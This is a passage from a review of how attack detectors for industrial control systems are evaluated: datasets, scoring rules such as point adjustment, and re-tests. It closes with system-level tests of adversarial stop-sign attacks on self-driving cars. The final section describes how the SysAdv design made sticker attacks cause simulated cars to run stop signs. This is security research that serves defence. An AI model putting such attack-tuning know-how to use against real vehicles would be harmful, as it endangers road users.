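The first dimension is the attacker's tactics. Kampourakis and colleagues group the entries in MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, into reconnaissance and staging (the attachment, the password and the move between networks), disruption of control (the changed set point) and impact (the flood). The second dimension, progression, is whether the recording covers the intrusion into the office, the attack on the plant, or the whole path from one to the other.

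The third dimension is the layer of the plant that the evidence comes from. The Purdue model, a standard way of drawing industrial networks, puts sensors and pumps at Level 0, PLCs at Level 1, operators' screens at Level 2, plant-wide operations at Level 3 and office systems above that. The fourth is provenance, or whether the recordings come from systems in real service, physical testbeds, emulated systems or simulations. The fifth is the quality of the labels, including whether they name the type of attack, whether they apply to packets, longer flows of traffic or rows of process data, and whether the attacks took place during the recording or were inserted afterwards.

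Of the 83 datasets, 85.5% cover disruption of control, 8.4% follow an attack from the office network to the plant, 15.7% come from systems in real service, and none has explicit evidence from Level 0. The Purdue levels do not apply to 42 of the datasets because the data come from household gadgets, other internet-connected devices or ordinary computer networks. Kampourakis and colleagues include these 42 in their percentages, although they warn against using them as substitutes for industrial data. The table below gives the same counts for the 41 industrial datasets alone, worked out from the review's listing.

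| | All 83 datasets | 41 industrial datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and staging | 46 (55%) | 22 (54%) |
| Disruption of control | 71 (86%) | 36 (88%) |
| Impact | 20 (24%) | 13 (32%) |
| From office network to plant | 7 (8%) | 6 (15%) |
| Entirely from systems in real service | 13 (16%) | 4 (10%) |
| Entirely from real service, with attacks | 6 (7%) | 0 |

The emphasis on disruption remains after the change, which may matter because the coding of the other 42 datasets is odd. KDD Cup 99, for instance, comes from a 1998 simulation of a military computer network with no industrial equipment, yet Kampourakis and colleagues code it as disruption of operational technology.

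A detector trained only on data from the disruption can learn what a disturbed process looks like, but testing it on the same kind of data doesn't show whether it would notice an attacker stealing a password or moving to an engineer's computer. An alarm would be most useful during those earlier steps, before the attacker has disturbed the physical process.

SWaT and WADI contain many sensor readings but do not fill the gap at Level 0. The review places both datasets at Levels 1 and 2 because the readings come from the PLCs and the supervisory system. If a sensor reports 1.5 metres to the PLC when the water stands at 4 metres, a recording from the PLC contains only the 1.5. To detect the false reading directly, a researcher would need a recording from the sensor's own wiring or an independent measurement of the water level. A detector working from PLC data can only infer that something is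 wrong, for instance because the pump has been running for an hour and the level has not changed.

Datasets also rarely include both network traffic and data from the physical process, which a researcher needs to trace a forged command to its effect. In the 2021 table by Conti and colleagues, three of 23 datasets have both. These are EPIC, which has no attacks; SWaT, whose labels mark whole batches of packets rather than individual malicious packets; and an eight-and-a-half-hour recording of a conveyor belt, a water pump and a pressure vessel, with 21 attacks. SPRITZ, a research group at the University of Padua, maintains an online catalogue that continues the survey and lists three more datasets as having both, including WADI.

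In 89.2% of the datasets, attacks were actually carried out during recording, but the labels often mark only a broad period as "attack". They don't show which component the attacker targeted or when the physical process began to deviate, so researchers can't measure how early a detector raised the alarm.

### Recordings of systems in real service

The zero is probably the most important number in the table. Thirteen datasets come entirely from systems in real service. Nine of those are recordings of internet-connected devices, including decoys that researchers put online to attract attackers. The other four have an industrial layer, but the review's columns for attack tactics and progression are empty for all four.

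Most of the four datasets are only loosely industrial. One contains traffic from a university campus's heating and ventilation system, which Conti and colleagues describe as seven days of normal operation. Two others, judging by their names, hold data on buildings. The fourth is an anonymised log of 30 days of events in an American power company's energy management system, and it also covers only normal operation. The review's corpus therefore includes attacks on laboratory plants and normal records from real systems, but no public recording of an attack on an industrial system in service.

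The nearest candidate is Electra, a recording of a railway's electric traction substation that includes reconnaissance, replay and false-data attacks. Conti and colleagues write that it comes from "a real scenario", Kampourakis and colleagues class it as a physical testbed, and Alqahtani and Hammoudeh class it as simulated. The substation was probably a laboratory reproduction, because Electra's makers launched the attacks from an extra device they attached to the network, which they would be unlikely to do on a railway in service.

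Some researchers do have access to real traffic. Kampourakis and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Rakas and colleagues in which five of 26 network-based detectors used data from real supervisory control systems. Lamberts and colleagues note that some private datasets may also come from real facilities. They counted a dataset as private if they could find no obvious way to get it, and they did not examine private datasets further because the papers described them too unevenly. Results on private data may well be good evidence for the people who have the data, but nobody else can check them.

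The main use of a public record of an attack on a running plant would be to check whether laboratory attacks resemble what intruders really do, which researchers now mostly have to assume. It would still leave questions open, because it would cover only one attack by one attacker on one plant.

### Tests on live data

None of the 18 studies that Kampourakis and colleagues examined reports a streaming evaluation, in which the detector receives data as they arrive. A test on a stored file can hide the fact that a detector is too slow to keep up with the plant, or that it depends on data that would not yet have arrived. It can also hide the fact that the detector's model of normal operation may go out of date as pumps wear and demand changes with the seasons. Only seven of the studies deal properly with how researchers split data between training and testing, and only two give a full account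 of reproducibility.

This finding supports only the conclusion that live tests of detectors are too rare, or too poorly documented, for survey writers to compare them. Nearly all of the 18 studies are surveys, which have no detectors of their own to test, so the check measures what survey writers discussed. It does not show that nobody has tested a detector on live data, although the review's wording sometimes suggests so. Conti and colleagues, whose survey is one of the 18, report that the makers of WUSTL-IIOT-2018, a dataset from a simulated water-tank control system, tested their detectors in an online phase as well as offline. iTrust's exercises on SWaT also let researchers and companies try their detectors against attacks in real time.

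### Testbeds that others can use

A researcher who finds no suitable recording could make one on a testbed. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh compare 24 of them in their roadmap, and give each a grade for fidelity and a mark for whether it is publicly available or open source. Setting the two columns side by side gives a striking result:

| Fidelity | Testbeds | Publicly available or open source |
|---|---|---|
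| High | 16 | 2 |
| Medium | 8 | 7 |

The testbeds available to outsiders are mostly software, which anyone can copy. The two exceptions rated high-fidelity are HAI and CrossTest, a rig that combines energy and manufacturing equipment. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh's ratings of fidelity and availability are rough. They define high fidelity as real industrial hardware or hardware-in-the-loop systems, but also give that rating to a network emulation that runs on virtual machines. They also mark one testbed as unavailable but describe it elsewhere as remotely accessible. Correcting a few such inconsistencies would not change the pattern.

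Software simulations also account for much of the recent growth in the range of industries that datasets cover. Kampourakis and colleagues report that earlier surveys criticized researchers for relying too heavily on water and energy data. The roadmap lists as simulated three railway datasets and one from a bottle-filling factory. These datasets give researchers new protocols and processes to study, but it is unclear how well the simulations match a real railway or factory.

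Alqahtani and Hammoudeh also complain that each study uses its own data, attacks and measures, so nobody can tell which detector is better. They recommend choosing a dataset for its fit to the research question, not its popularity, and then testing in several environments. This is sound advice, but it is in tension with their wish for standard benchmarks, since SWaT is useful for comparison because so many people have used it.

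### Where the audits disagree

All these counts depend on someone reading a description and deciding how to classify a dataset. In the audit by Lamberts and colleagues, one author did all the detailed reading and coding. Kampourakis and colleagues used fixed rules, but they admit that some uncertainty remains and that errors in the earlier surveys can carry over into theirs.

Surveys describe the attacks in SWaT very differently. Lamberts and colleagues classify them as physical manipulations of the plant, Conti and colleagues as injection and "others", and Alqahtani and Hammoudeh as false data injection, replay and denial of service. Kampourakis and colleagues count SWaT among the seven datasets that follow an attack from the office network to the plant. Yet they also cite a 2024 survey by Martins and colleagues that found no realistic attack of this kind in any dataset it covered, and they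 list SWaT among those datasets.

The confusion may come from two meanings of "stage". SWaT's makers classified their attacks by how many stages and devices each one affects, where a stage is a step in water treatment, such as filtration or dechlorination. The meta-review's category covers any "cross-stage or multi-stage scenario", where the stages are those of an intrusion. A multi-stage attack on SWaT would seem to fit the category even if it never involved an office network. The 2019 malware recordings may fit it better, but few researchers use them.

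Two more of the seven, BATADAL and NF-UQ-NIDS, look doubtful. BATADAL contains only simulated readings from the supervisory system, so it cannot show an intrusion into an office network. NF-UQ-NIDS is a general network dataset with no industrial layer. Without these two and SWaT, four of the 83 datasets remain, or about 5%.

Surveys disagree about whether the EPIC dataset contains attacks. Kampourakis and colleagues classify it as containing disruption and impact. Conti and colleagues and the SPRITZ catalogue list no attacks, and iTrust's own description lists only combinations of generators and loads. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh describe normal operation in their text but list false data injection and replay in their table. A researcher who chose EPIC from that table to test an attack detector would find no attacks in the data.

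The choice of earlier surveys affects the results even more than the coding does. Thirty of the meta-review's 83 datasets come only from Alex and colleagues' 2023 survey of data from internet-connected devices. Without that survey, the share of non-industrial datasets would fall from 51% to 26%, and the share from systems in real service from 16% to 9%. Kampourakis and colleagues say that their figures describe the datasets they found, not every dataset that exists, and these two shares are best read that way. No dataset both comes from an industrial system in real service and includes attacks. That finding does not depend on Alex and colleagues' survey, because all the real-service datasets that come only from it are recordings of internet-connected devices.

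The meta-review also leaves out at least five industrial datasets that appear in the roadmap, presumably because none of the 18 studies it covers discussed them. Two are on railways, one comes from a hardware-in-the-loop rig at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, and two come from laboratory testbeds with several kinds of equipment. None of the five comes from a plant in service, so adding them would lower the share of operational data from 15.7% to 14.8%.

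## What happens when attack detectors are re-tested on the shared datasets

Researchers who repeat the test in a detector paper often get the same results. In *IPAL*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2022) re-ran eight published detectors for industrial systems and reproduced the results of seven, but could not get the original data for the eighth. Problems appear when researchers change the test, for example by leaving one kind of attack out of the training data or by counting alarms differently.

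### Attacks missing from the training data

Many detectors are classifiers trained on labelled traffic. A common test shuffles the packets, trains the classifier on 80% of them and tests it on the rest. Almost every attack in the test then has close copies in the training data. The test therefore measures how well the classifier recognises attacks it has already seen, but the main argument for using machine learning here is that it should also catch new ones.

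In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested that argument on the Morris-Gas pipeline data. They used three published classifiers: a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between normal and malicious packets) and a BLSTM (a neural network that reads sequences). They withheld one category of attack from training, measured how many of its packets each classifier still detected, and repeated this for all seven categories.

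When the detectors had not trained on the type of attack being tested, their recall collapsed. The random forest's recall on forged parameter commands, such as a changed target pressure, fell from 97.8% to 2.2%, and the BLSTM's recall on forged commands that change a device's state fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision barely changed in any of these runs, so it would not have revealed the problem.

The random forest and the BLSTM still caught nearly all attacks in only one category, those that used abnormal Modbus function codes, which specify the type of request sent to a device. This was probably because the reconnaissance attacks, which stayed in the training data, also use codes that never occur in normal traffic. The support vector machine caught only 54.1% of the attacks in this category.

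A second experiment supports that explanation. Kus and colleagues trained the random forest on only the simpler of two kinds of false pressure reading, and it detected 55.0% of the more complex kind. Adding the five other attack categories to the training data raised that to only 55.8%.

Even within a category, detection depended on how plausible the attack's values were. Three of the attacks send random pressure values. Two of these produce readings such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and all three classifiers caught them without having trained on them. The third mostly sends plausible values, such as 7.52, and recall on it dropped sharply when Kus and colleagues left it out of training. They conclude that the classifiers mostly learned signatures of known attacks, which older, rule-based detectors already use.

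The study covers one dataset and three classifiers. To test more detectors, Kus and colleagues contacted the teams behind four other recent papers, but only one replied, and it refused. They then tried to rebuild those detectors from the published descriptions but could not reproduce the results. The findings also don't apply to detectors that train only on normal operation, since every attack is new to them.

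### Thresholds against neural networks

Detectors that learn normal operation are often complicated neural networks. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) tested whether this complexity is necessary. Their alternative, SIMPLE, uses minimal checks such as a lower and an upper limit for each sensor. For the village tank, which normally holds between two and four metres of water, such a check would raise an alarm at 4.1 metres. On four industrial datasets, the simple checks performed about as well as complex detectors from earlier papers.

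A later comparison by Lamberts and colleagues also supports this. They tested SIMPLE on the SWaT water treatment data against four detectors that were more elaborate, including one neural network. SIMPLE scored highest on a version of F1 designed for time series, mainly because its alarms started and stopped at close to the same times as the attacks.

Other scores on SWaT show little sign of steady progress. In their survey, Conti and colleagues report an F1 of 0.879 for principal component analysis, a century-old statistical method that looks for linear relations between variables, and 0.81 for MAD-GAN, a neural network. They attribute the older method's success to the many linear relations between SWaT's sensors and actuators. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 for a more recent detector. These papers may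 have prepared and scored the data differently, so the ranking is approximate, but a new detector should at least have to beat a simple one under identical conditions.

These results may mean that industrial processes are so regular that simple checks are enough, or that the attacks in the datasets are crude and push readings so far out of range that almost any method would detect them. If the attacks are crude, detection should be harder on a dataset with subtler ones, and there is some evidence that it is. The 2026 detector's F1 falls to 0.615 on the WADI water distribution data. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins* attributes this partly to three of WADI's 15 attacks, in which the false data stay within one standard deviation of the normal noise.

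### Faults in the data

A detector trained on normal operation relies on the plant behaving the same way during the test, apart from the attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, checked whether it did with a variant of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The standard test compares the share of a sensor's readings that fall below each possible value in the training and test periods, and uses the largest difference to measure how much the sensor's behaviour has changed. They modified the test because a slight shift in the average can produce a large difference.

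Many SWaT variables differed greatly between the training and test periods, while all but one matched closely in the simulated BATADAL data. A detector trained on SWaT can therefore raise alarms because the plant has changed, and some of those alarms will coincide with attacks by chance and count as correct. Wolsing and colleagues cite a 2020 statistical analysis by Turrin and colleagues as further evidence of problems with widely used industrial datasets.

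Kravchik and Shabtai recommend choosing a detector's input variables by comparing the training and test periods when both are available. This gives cleaner results, but it uses information about the test days that a plant would not have in advance.

Labels can also be wrong. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found at least one serious flaw in most of the series they examined from popular general-purpose benchmarks, including those from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA. They concluded that much of the field's apparent progress might be illusory. *PaAno* (2026) describes some of the known faults. Some readings labelled as anomalies look just like normal ones, and some benchmarks place the only anomaly at the end of a series, where a detector could score well by giving later readings higher anomaly scores. *PaAno* uses a newer collection, TSB-AD, whose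 makers corrected the labels.

These criticisms concern server, spacecraft and similar data, so they do not necessarily apply to water plants. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) re-examined industrial data and found a different problem: the effects of attacks vary between datasets. It measured how strongly short windows of SWaT, WADI and HAI data spike, drift, oscillate or repeat. SWaT's attacks mainly change oscillation and reduce repetition, HAI's mainly cause spikes and drift, and WADI's cause smaller changes of the same kind as HAI's. Oscillation in WADI did not differ significantly between attacks and normal operation (p = 0.732). A detector tuned to oscillation could therefore perform very well on SWaT and fail on WADI, even though both datasets label these events "attack".

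### Point adjustment

For several years, many papers on anomaly detection in time series used a scoring rule called point adjustment, introduced by Xu and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. The detector marks each second as alarm or no alarm.
2. The scorer looks at each labelled attack. If at least one second in it has an alarm, the scorer changes every second of that attack to "alarm".
3. Alarms and silences outside the attacks stay as they were.
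4. The scorer calculates precision, recall and F1 from the changed marks.

Point adjustment has a sensible motive, since one alarm during an attack may be enough to alert an operator. But in an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises one detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

It can do the same for a detector with no skill at all. Suppose a recording lasts 100,000 seconds and contains 40 attacks of 300 seconds each, so that attacks fill 12% of it. A program ignores the data and raises an alarm at random in 1% of seconds. On average it raises 120 alarms during attacks and 880 during normal operation. The chance that a given attack contains at least one alarm is

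1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951,

so about 38 of the 40 attacks contain one, and point adjustment credits the program with all of their seconds.

| | Unadjusted | Point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds counted as detected | 120 | about 11,400 |
| Normal seconds with a false alarm | 880 | 880 |
| Precision | 12% | 93% |
| Recall | 1% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The score rises because one alarm that happens to fall within an attack counts as 300 correct seconds, while a false alarm counts as only one wrong second. Longer attacks inflate the score more. If the attacks lasted ten seconds each and still filled 12% of the recording, the same random alarms would get an adjusted F1 of only 0.16.

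SWaT is especially vulnerable because a single attack accounts for 63% of its attack readings, according to Lamberts and colleagues. That attack lasts about nine and a half hours, based on the dataset sizes that Woo and colleagues give. A detector that raised only one alarm in the entire test, at any point during that attack, would have an adjusted precision of 100%, a recall of 63% and an F1 of 0.77.

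Kim and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2022 by showing that point adjustment can give random scores a near-perfect F1, and that random scores might outperform several detectors that were new at the time. A high F1 from those years means little unless the paper makes clear whether it used point adjustment.

### Scores that take time into account

Unadjusted scores can also mislead because they weight attacks by length. On SWaT, a detector that misses the longest attack loses 63 percentage points of recall, however many others it catches. Accuracy is even less useful, since a detector that never raises an alarm is right 88% of the time on SWaT.

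Researchers have proposed many intermediate rules. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) collects several, and *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) adds one that counts events instead of seconds. The table shows the results of applying some of these rules to the random alarms from the example above.

| Scoring rule | What counts | F1 of random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Every second separately | 0.02 |
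| Point adjustment | One alarm earns the whole attack | 0.94 |
| Delay limit of 30 seconds | One alarm in the first 30 seconds earns the whole attack | 0.39 |
| Minimum coverage of 20% | Alarms in a fifth of the attack earn the rest | 0.02 |
| Composite F-score | Recall counts attacks, precision counts seconds | 0.21 |
| Event-wise | Each attack and each false alarm counts once | 0.08 |

*Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends the composite score where one warning during an attack is enough. Random alarms score 0.21 on it, the same as a detector whose alarm never stops, so readers who know that baseline can discount the seemingly generous figure. *TimeSeriesBench* defends crediting a detector with a whole attack for one alarm, on the grounds that real-time monitoring works that way, but it counts each attack only once so that long attacks do not outweigh the false alarms. It also suggests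 a limit on how late an alarm can come and still count, since an alarm after a tank has overflowed is of little use.

Time-aware precision and recall are more elaborate. As *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) explains, each has two parts. For recall, the first part is the share of attacks that the alarms cover by at least a set fraction θ, and the second reflects how much of each attack they cover. A weight α combines them:

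time-aware recall = α × detection part + (1 − α) × coverage part

The values of θ and α determine whether a brief alarm adds to the score, so two papers that use the same metric with different values can report scores that are not comparable.

Some metrics also give partial credit for alarms just outside an attack, on the grounds that labels are imprecise. Widening this margin raises every detector's score, including a random one's. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a correction from the study of clustering, which subtracts what chance alone would earn:

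corrected score = (score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score)

Applied to the point-adjusted example, the random alarms would get 0 and a detector with an F1 of 0.96 would get only 0.33.

Lamberts and colleagues included a program that raised alarms at random half the time in their SWaT comparison. It ranked last, as it should, on one set of new metrics, the enhanced time-aware metrics. But on the F1 version of another new set, the affiliation metrics, which score how close in time alarms and attacks are, it beat two published detectors, PASAD and TABOR.

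In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) ran a larger test on six general benchmarks, none of them SWaT, WADI or HAI, to measure how often random scores reach at least 90% of the best real detector's result. A single random attempt did so on at most 11% of series for affiliation F1 and at most 2% for metrics based on precision and recall curves. When only the best of several random attempts is reported, this share rises quickly for affiliation F1, to a quarter of the series with three attempts and 98% with 41. For metrics built on ROC curves, which plot recall against the false-positive rate, it takes about ten attempts to reach a quarter of the series. The share hardly changes for the precision-based metrics and the minimum-coverage rule.

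The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Lyu compares random scores with the best detector on each series, whereas Lamberts and colleagues found that random scores beat two weaker detectors. Lyu's result also applies to honest researchers. Anyone who trains a detector from 41 random starting points and reports the best run can benefit from luck in a similar way, so the number of attempts should be reported with the score. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) classifies metrics as resistant to random alarms based mainly on their design, and Lyu's experiment is a good reason to test that resistance as well.

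A plain chart of the alarms is sometimes more informative than any of these numbers. In the comparison by Lamberts and colleagues, one detector, which learns rules that always hold in normal operation, outperformed the others on many metrics. A chart showed that it constantly raised brief false alarms, which would make it the least usable of the group. It scored poorly only on the enhanced time-aware metrics.

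### From SWaT to WADI and HAI

If a detector does well on SWaT under a fair scoring rule, it may still do badly in another plant. The *IPAL* experiments tested this by translating recordings in nine industrial protocols into one common format, so that the same detector could run on all of them. Wolsing and colleagues chose three detectors that their makers had tested on SWaT:

- Seq2Seq-NN, a neural network, predicts the plant's next state from recent readings and compares it with what happens.
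- PASAD looks for changes in the structure of a sensor's readings.
- TABOR models how actuators such as pumps and valves affect a sensor.

The original results could not be compared because PASAD was evaluated by looking at graphs, TABOR introduced its own metrics, and Seq2Seq-NN counted an attack as detected even if the alarm came up to 15 minutes after the attack ended.

Wolsing and colleagues trained each detector from scratch on normal data from each dataset, so they tested whether the method works on other datasets, not whether a detector trained in one plant would work in another without retraining. Each cell gives the number of attacks detected and the number of false alarms.

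| Detector | SWaT, first stage | WADI, first stage | HAI, boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq-NN | 10 detected, 17 false | 8 detected, 6 false | 2 detected, 5 false |
| PASAD | 6 detected, 18 false | 2 detected, 3 false | 2 detected, 22 false |
| TABOR | 9 detected, 0 false | 4 detected, 0 false | 35 detected, 23 false |

TABOR flagged most of the HAI recording as an attack, so its 35 detections came with a precision of 1.2%. HAI's boiler data are noisier than the water data and repeat less regularly, which made them hard for all three detectors. PASAD's weak result on WADI may be partly due to the computing limits it ran into when training on the larger dataset.

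Wolsing and colleagues conclude that Seq2Seq-NN "indeed generalizes". That seems fair for WADI, a similar water system, but generous for HAI, where the detector found only two attacks. The table also shows that second-by-second recall can be misleading. On SWaT, Seq2Seq-NN detected more attacks than PASAD, but its recall was 4.0% against PASAD's 63.9%, probably because PASAD caught the very long attack.

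Detectors that watch network traffic also had mixed results. Wolsing and colleagues re-tested one that checks the timing of messages and one that checks their order, both of which their makers had tested by inserting artificial attacks into existing recordings. On a power-grid recording with more advanced attacks, the main version of the timing detector caught nothing, while the order detector caught 95% of malicious packets without a false alarm. On a recording in which an attacker intercepts and alters Modbus messages, the timing detector caught 98% and the order detector caught nothing, because the attack doesn't change the order of messages. Averaging the results from both recordings would make the detectors look mediocre, although each is useful against certain attacks.

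The 2026 detector's F1 fell from 0.832 on SWaT to 0.615 on WADI, which suggests that performance drops a lot even between two water systems from the same laboratory. The detector was still the best of the methods compared on WADI. Kampourakis and colleagues describe the evidence on whether detectors generalise across datasets as limited.

### The case for keeping flawed benchmarks

The best argument for keeping the shared datasets, despite their many faults, is that researchers found those faults because the data were public. Anyone can open SWaT and see that one attack makes up most of the attack time. If a company reports 99% recall on private data from its own plant, nobody outside can check whether the labels are right, whether the test attacks also appeared in training, or whether a simple threshold would have done as well.

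Private data remain common. In the *IPAL* survey of 53 detectors, 47% of the papers used only proprietary datasets and 75% published no code or other materials. Shared data make comparison easier. Lamberts and colleagues found that the average paper up to 2021 compared its detector with 0.5 others. Papers that used SWaT compared theirs with 2.4 on average, although they could have compared them with about ten.

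The counterargument is that researchers tailor their work to the peculiarities of a popular benchmark, and that exposing an error does not stop them from repeating it. Researchers have known since 2014 that second-by-second scores can mislead on industrial time series. Yet such scores made up 89.8% of the metrics in the papers up to 2021, and only 16 of 609 papers used the newer time-aware metrics.

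Both sides are partly right, and they disagree largely about what the benchmark is for. A shared dataset is useful for refuting a claim about a detector, because one re-test with a withheld attack or a random detector can be enough. But good results on that dataset are weak evidence that the detector will protect a different plant, and a better metric would not change that.

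## Simulated and full-vehicle tests of self-driving cars and drones

Most results on attacks against self-driving cars, like the detector scores on shared datasets, come from tests of individual components. But a car may still stop at a sign even if its camera software misses the sign in nine out of ten frames.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Most self-driving cars pass each camera frame through a chain of programs. An object detector finds objects such as signs in the image. A tracker links detections from frame to frame and keeps a list of the objects around the car. Sensor fusion combines the camera's objects with those from lidar, radar or a stored map. A planner decides when to brake, and a controller turns the decision into pedal and steering commands. Any of the later programs can cancel a detector's mistake.

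The important frames are those just before the braking point, because a miss in the last few metres comes after the car has started braking. At speed v and deceleration a, a car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 18.4 metres at 25 mph and 3.4 m/s².

The example below uses that car with the settings from a test by Shen and colleagues. The camera software processes 20 frames a second, so the car moves 0.56 metres per frame. The tracker lists a sign after four frames with a detection and drops it after 40 frames in a row without one. The pattern of detections and misses is invented.

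| Frame | Distance to the stop line | Detector | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 45 to 43 m | Finds the sign | Lists it in frame 4 |
| 5–29 | 43 to 29 m | Misses it | Keeps it, after 25 misses |
| 30 | 29 m | Finds it once | Resets the count to zero |
| 31–48 | 28 to 19 m | Misses it | Keeps it, after 18 misses |
| 49 | 18 m | Misses it | Still lists it, so the planner brakes |

The sticker prevented detection of the sign in 43 of the first 48 frames (90%), but the car still braked on time. An occasional detection after that would keep the sign on the tracker's list until the car stopped. Without the single detection in frame 30, the tracker would have dropped the sign in frame 44 and the car would have driven on.

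An attacker needs the detector to miss the sign in many consecutive frames, which the percentage of frames missed does not measure. If frames were independent, a sticker that works in 90% of them would hide the sign throughout a given run of 40 frames only 1.5% of the time, and one that works in 98% would do so 45% of the time. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that even 98% success on single detections may not be enough to affect tracking. Real misses probably cluster, because neighbouring frames share the same light and angle, so long runs should be more common than they would be if frames were independent.

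Fusion adds another obstacle for the attacker, since an object removed from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. But tracking and prediction software can also make a distant false detection dangerous. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens when an attacker fires laser pulses at a lidar to create a ghost car. A ghost within five metres would make the victim brake hard, but it is difficult to produce on modern lidars. A moving ghost at medium range is easier. The tracker registers it as a real car, the prediction software extends its path into the victim's lane, and the planner brakes.

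### How many studies tested the whole vehicle

The survey by Shen and colleagues, first published in 2022 and later revised, counted how often researchers had run system-level tests. It covers 53 papers but has 63 entries, because a paper that attacks two components counts twice. Only 16 of the 63 entries (25.4%) included a system-level test, and the rest tested components alone. For camera object detection, the most popular target, the system-level share was 7.4%. Among the papers with system-level tests, the survey lists three that used a real vehicle and eight that used simulation.

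In a separate survey of drone security, every attack paper tested the effect on the whole drone, a much better record than that of driving research. Shen and colleagues conclude that driving research lags behind related fields. The comparison is a little harsh, because a research car costs about $250,000, far more than a small drone. More than half of the drone attacks also went through software or radio links, and someone who takes over a drone's control link can see at once whether the drone follows commands.

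Later surveys of related questions give no sign that the problem has gone away. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out where the vehicle is), researchers had evaluated only four (7%) under sensor fusion. The 7% is not an update of the 25.4%, because whether an attack was tested under sensor fusion is a narrower question than whether it was tested on the whole vehicle.

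*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies on differences between simulated and real driving tests. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 compared sensor data or perception results. These studies concern testing in general, not attacks, but they too measure components more often than safety outcomes.

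A test can cover a complete driving system without being closed-loop. *AD$^2$* (2026) points out that researchers can run an entire driving system on recorded sensor data and compare its planned path with an expert's. Because the data is recorded, the system's decisions cannot affect the sensor data it receives next.

### PASS and the stop-sign experiment

Shen and colleagues built PASS (Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security), an open platform for system-level attack tests, in response to their count. A bridge carries sensor data from a simulated vehicle to the driving software and commands back to the vehicle. A tester can put a doctored object into the scene, alter the sensor data on the bridge, or replace one of the driving programs. The platform calculates component scores and driving results, such as how often the car crossed the stop line.

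They used it to test three published attacks that hide stop signs, none of which had been tested at the system level before. The scenarios covered 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three weather conditions and three lighting conditions. Two of the attacks never made the car cross the stop line. The third, ShapeShifter, succeeded only at 10 mph.

Component scores did not predict how the car would behave. At 25 mph in midday sun, ShapeShifter hid the stop sign from the detector in every frame within 10 metres, in 88% of frames within 20 metres and in 69% within 30 metres. The car still stopped properly in all ten runs, because the tracker had registered the sign from farther away and did not drop it in time for the attack to work.

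The tracker's settings also explain why speed mattered so much. At 10 mph, the car covers nine metres in 40 frames and needs three metres to brake, so an attack succeeds if it works within 12 metres of the sign. At 25 mph, it has to work from about 41 metres away to 18 metres away. When the driving software could also look up the sign in a stored map, ShapeShifter failed even at 10 mph.

The experiment's detailed results cover changes in weather and light only at 25 mph, and only one change at a time. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce one of the attacks, SIB, so they simulated it by making the detector fail as often as the original paper had reported.

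### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, combined real-world measurements with simulation. They printed full-size stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from the driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and ran the videos through four object detectors to measure the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then randomly deleted the car's detections to match those rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and speed control from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

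None of the five attack-detector combinations made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph in conditions where it stopped for a clean sign. The most successful attack had an average component success rate of 71.2%.

That 71.2% overstates the attack's effect. It is the share of missed frames averaged over all nine distances, and most of it comes from distances beyond 20 metres, where this detector, YOLO v2, could not find even a clean sign. Averaging the published rates for the clean sign in the same way gives 66.4% missed, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

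Wang and colleagues then asked whether better-designed attacks would do more, and found two faults in the old designs. Attackers optimise a sticker on images of the sign at many sizes, and earlier papers chose those sizes evenly. A moving car does not see them evenly. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with size s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at speed v and the camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames per unit of size is

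dF/ds = ηfL / (v s²)

so a sign appears at a given small size in four times as many frames as at twice that size. The second fault was that the old designs spread their effort over all distances, including those too close to the sign to affect braking. The new design, SysAdv, samples sizes by the formula and concentrates on the distances that matter. The table shows how often the car ran the sign, with ten runs per cell.

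| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

With both changes, the average rises from zero to about 70%, compared with 20% when only the sizes change and 28% when only the distances change. The 10% result also needed an extra adjustment to the sticker.

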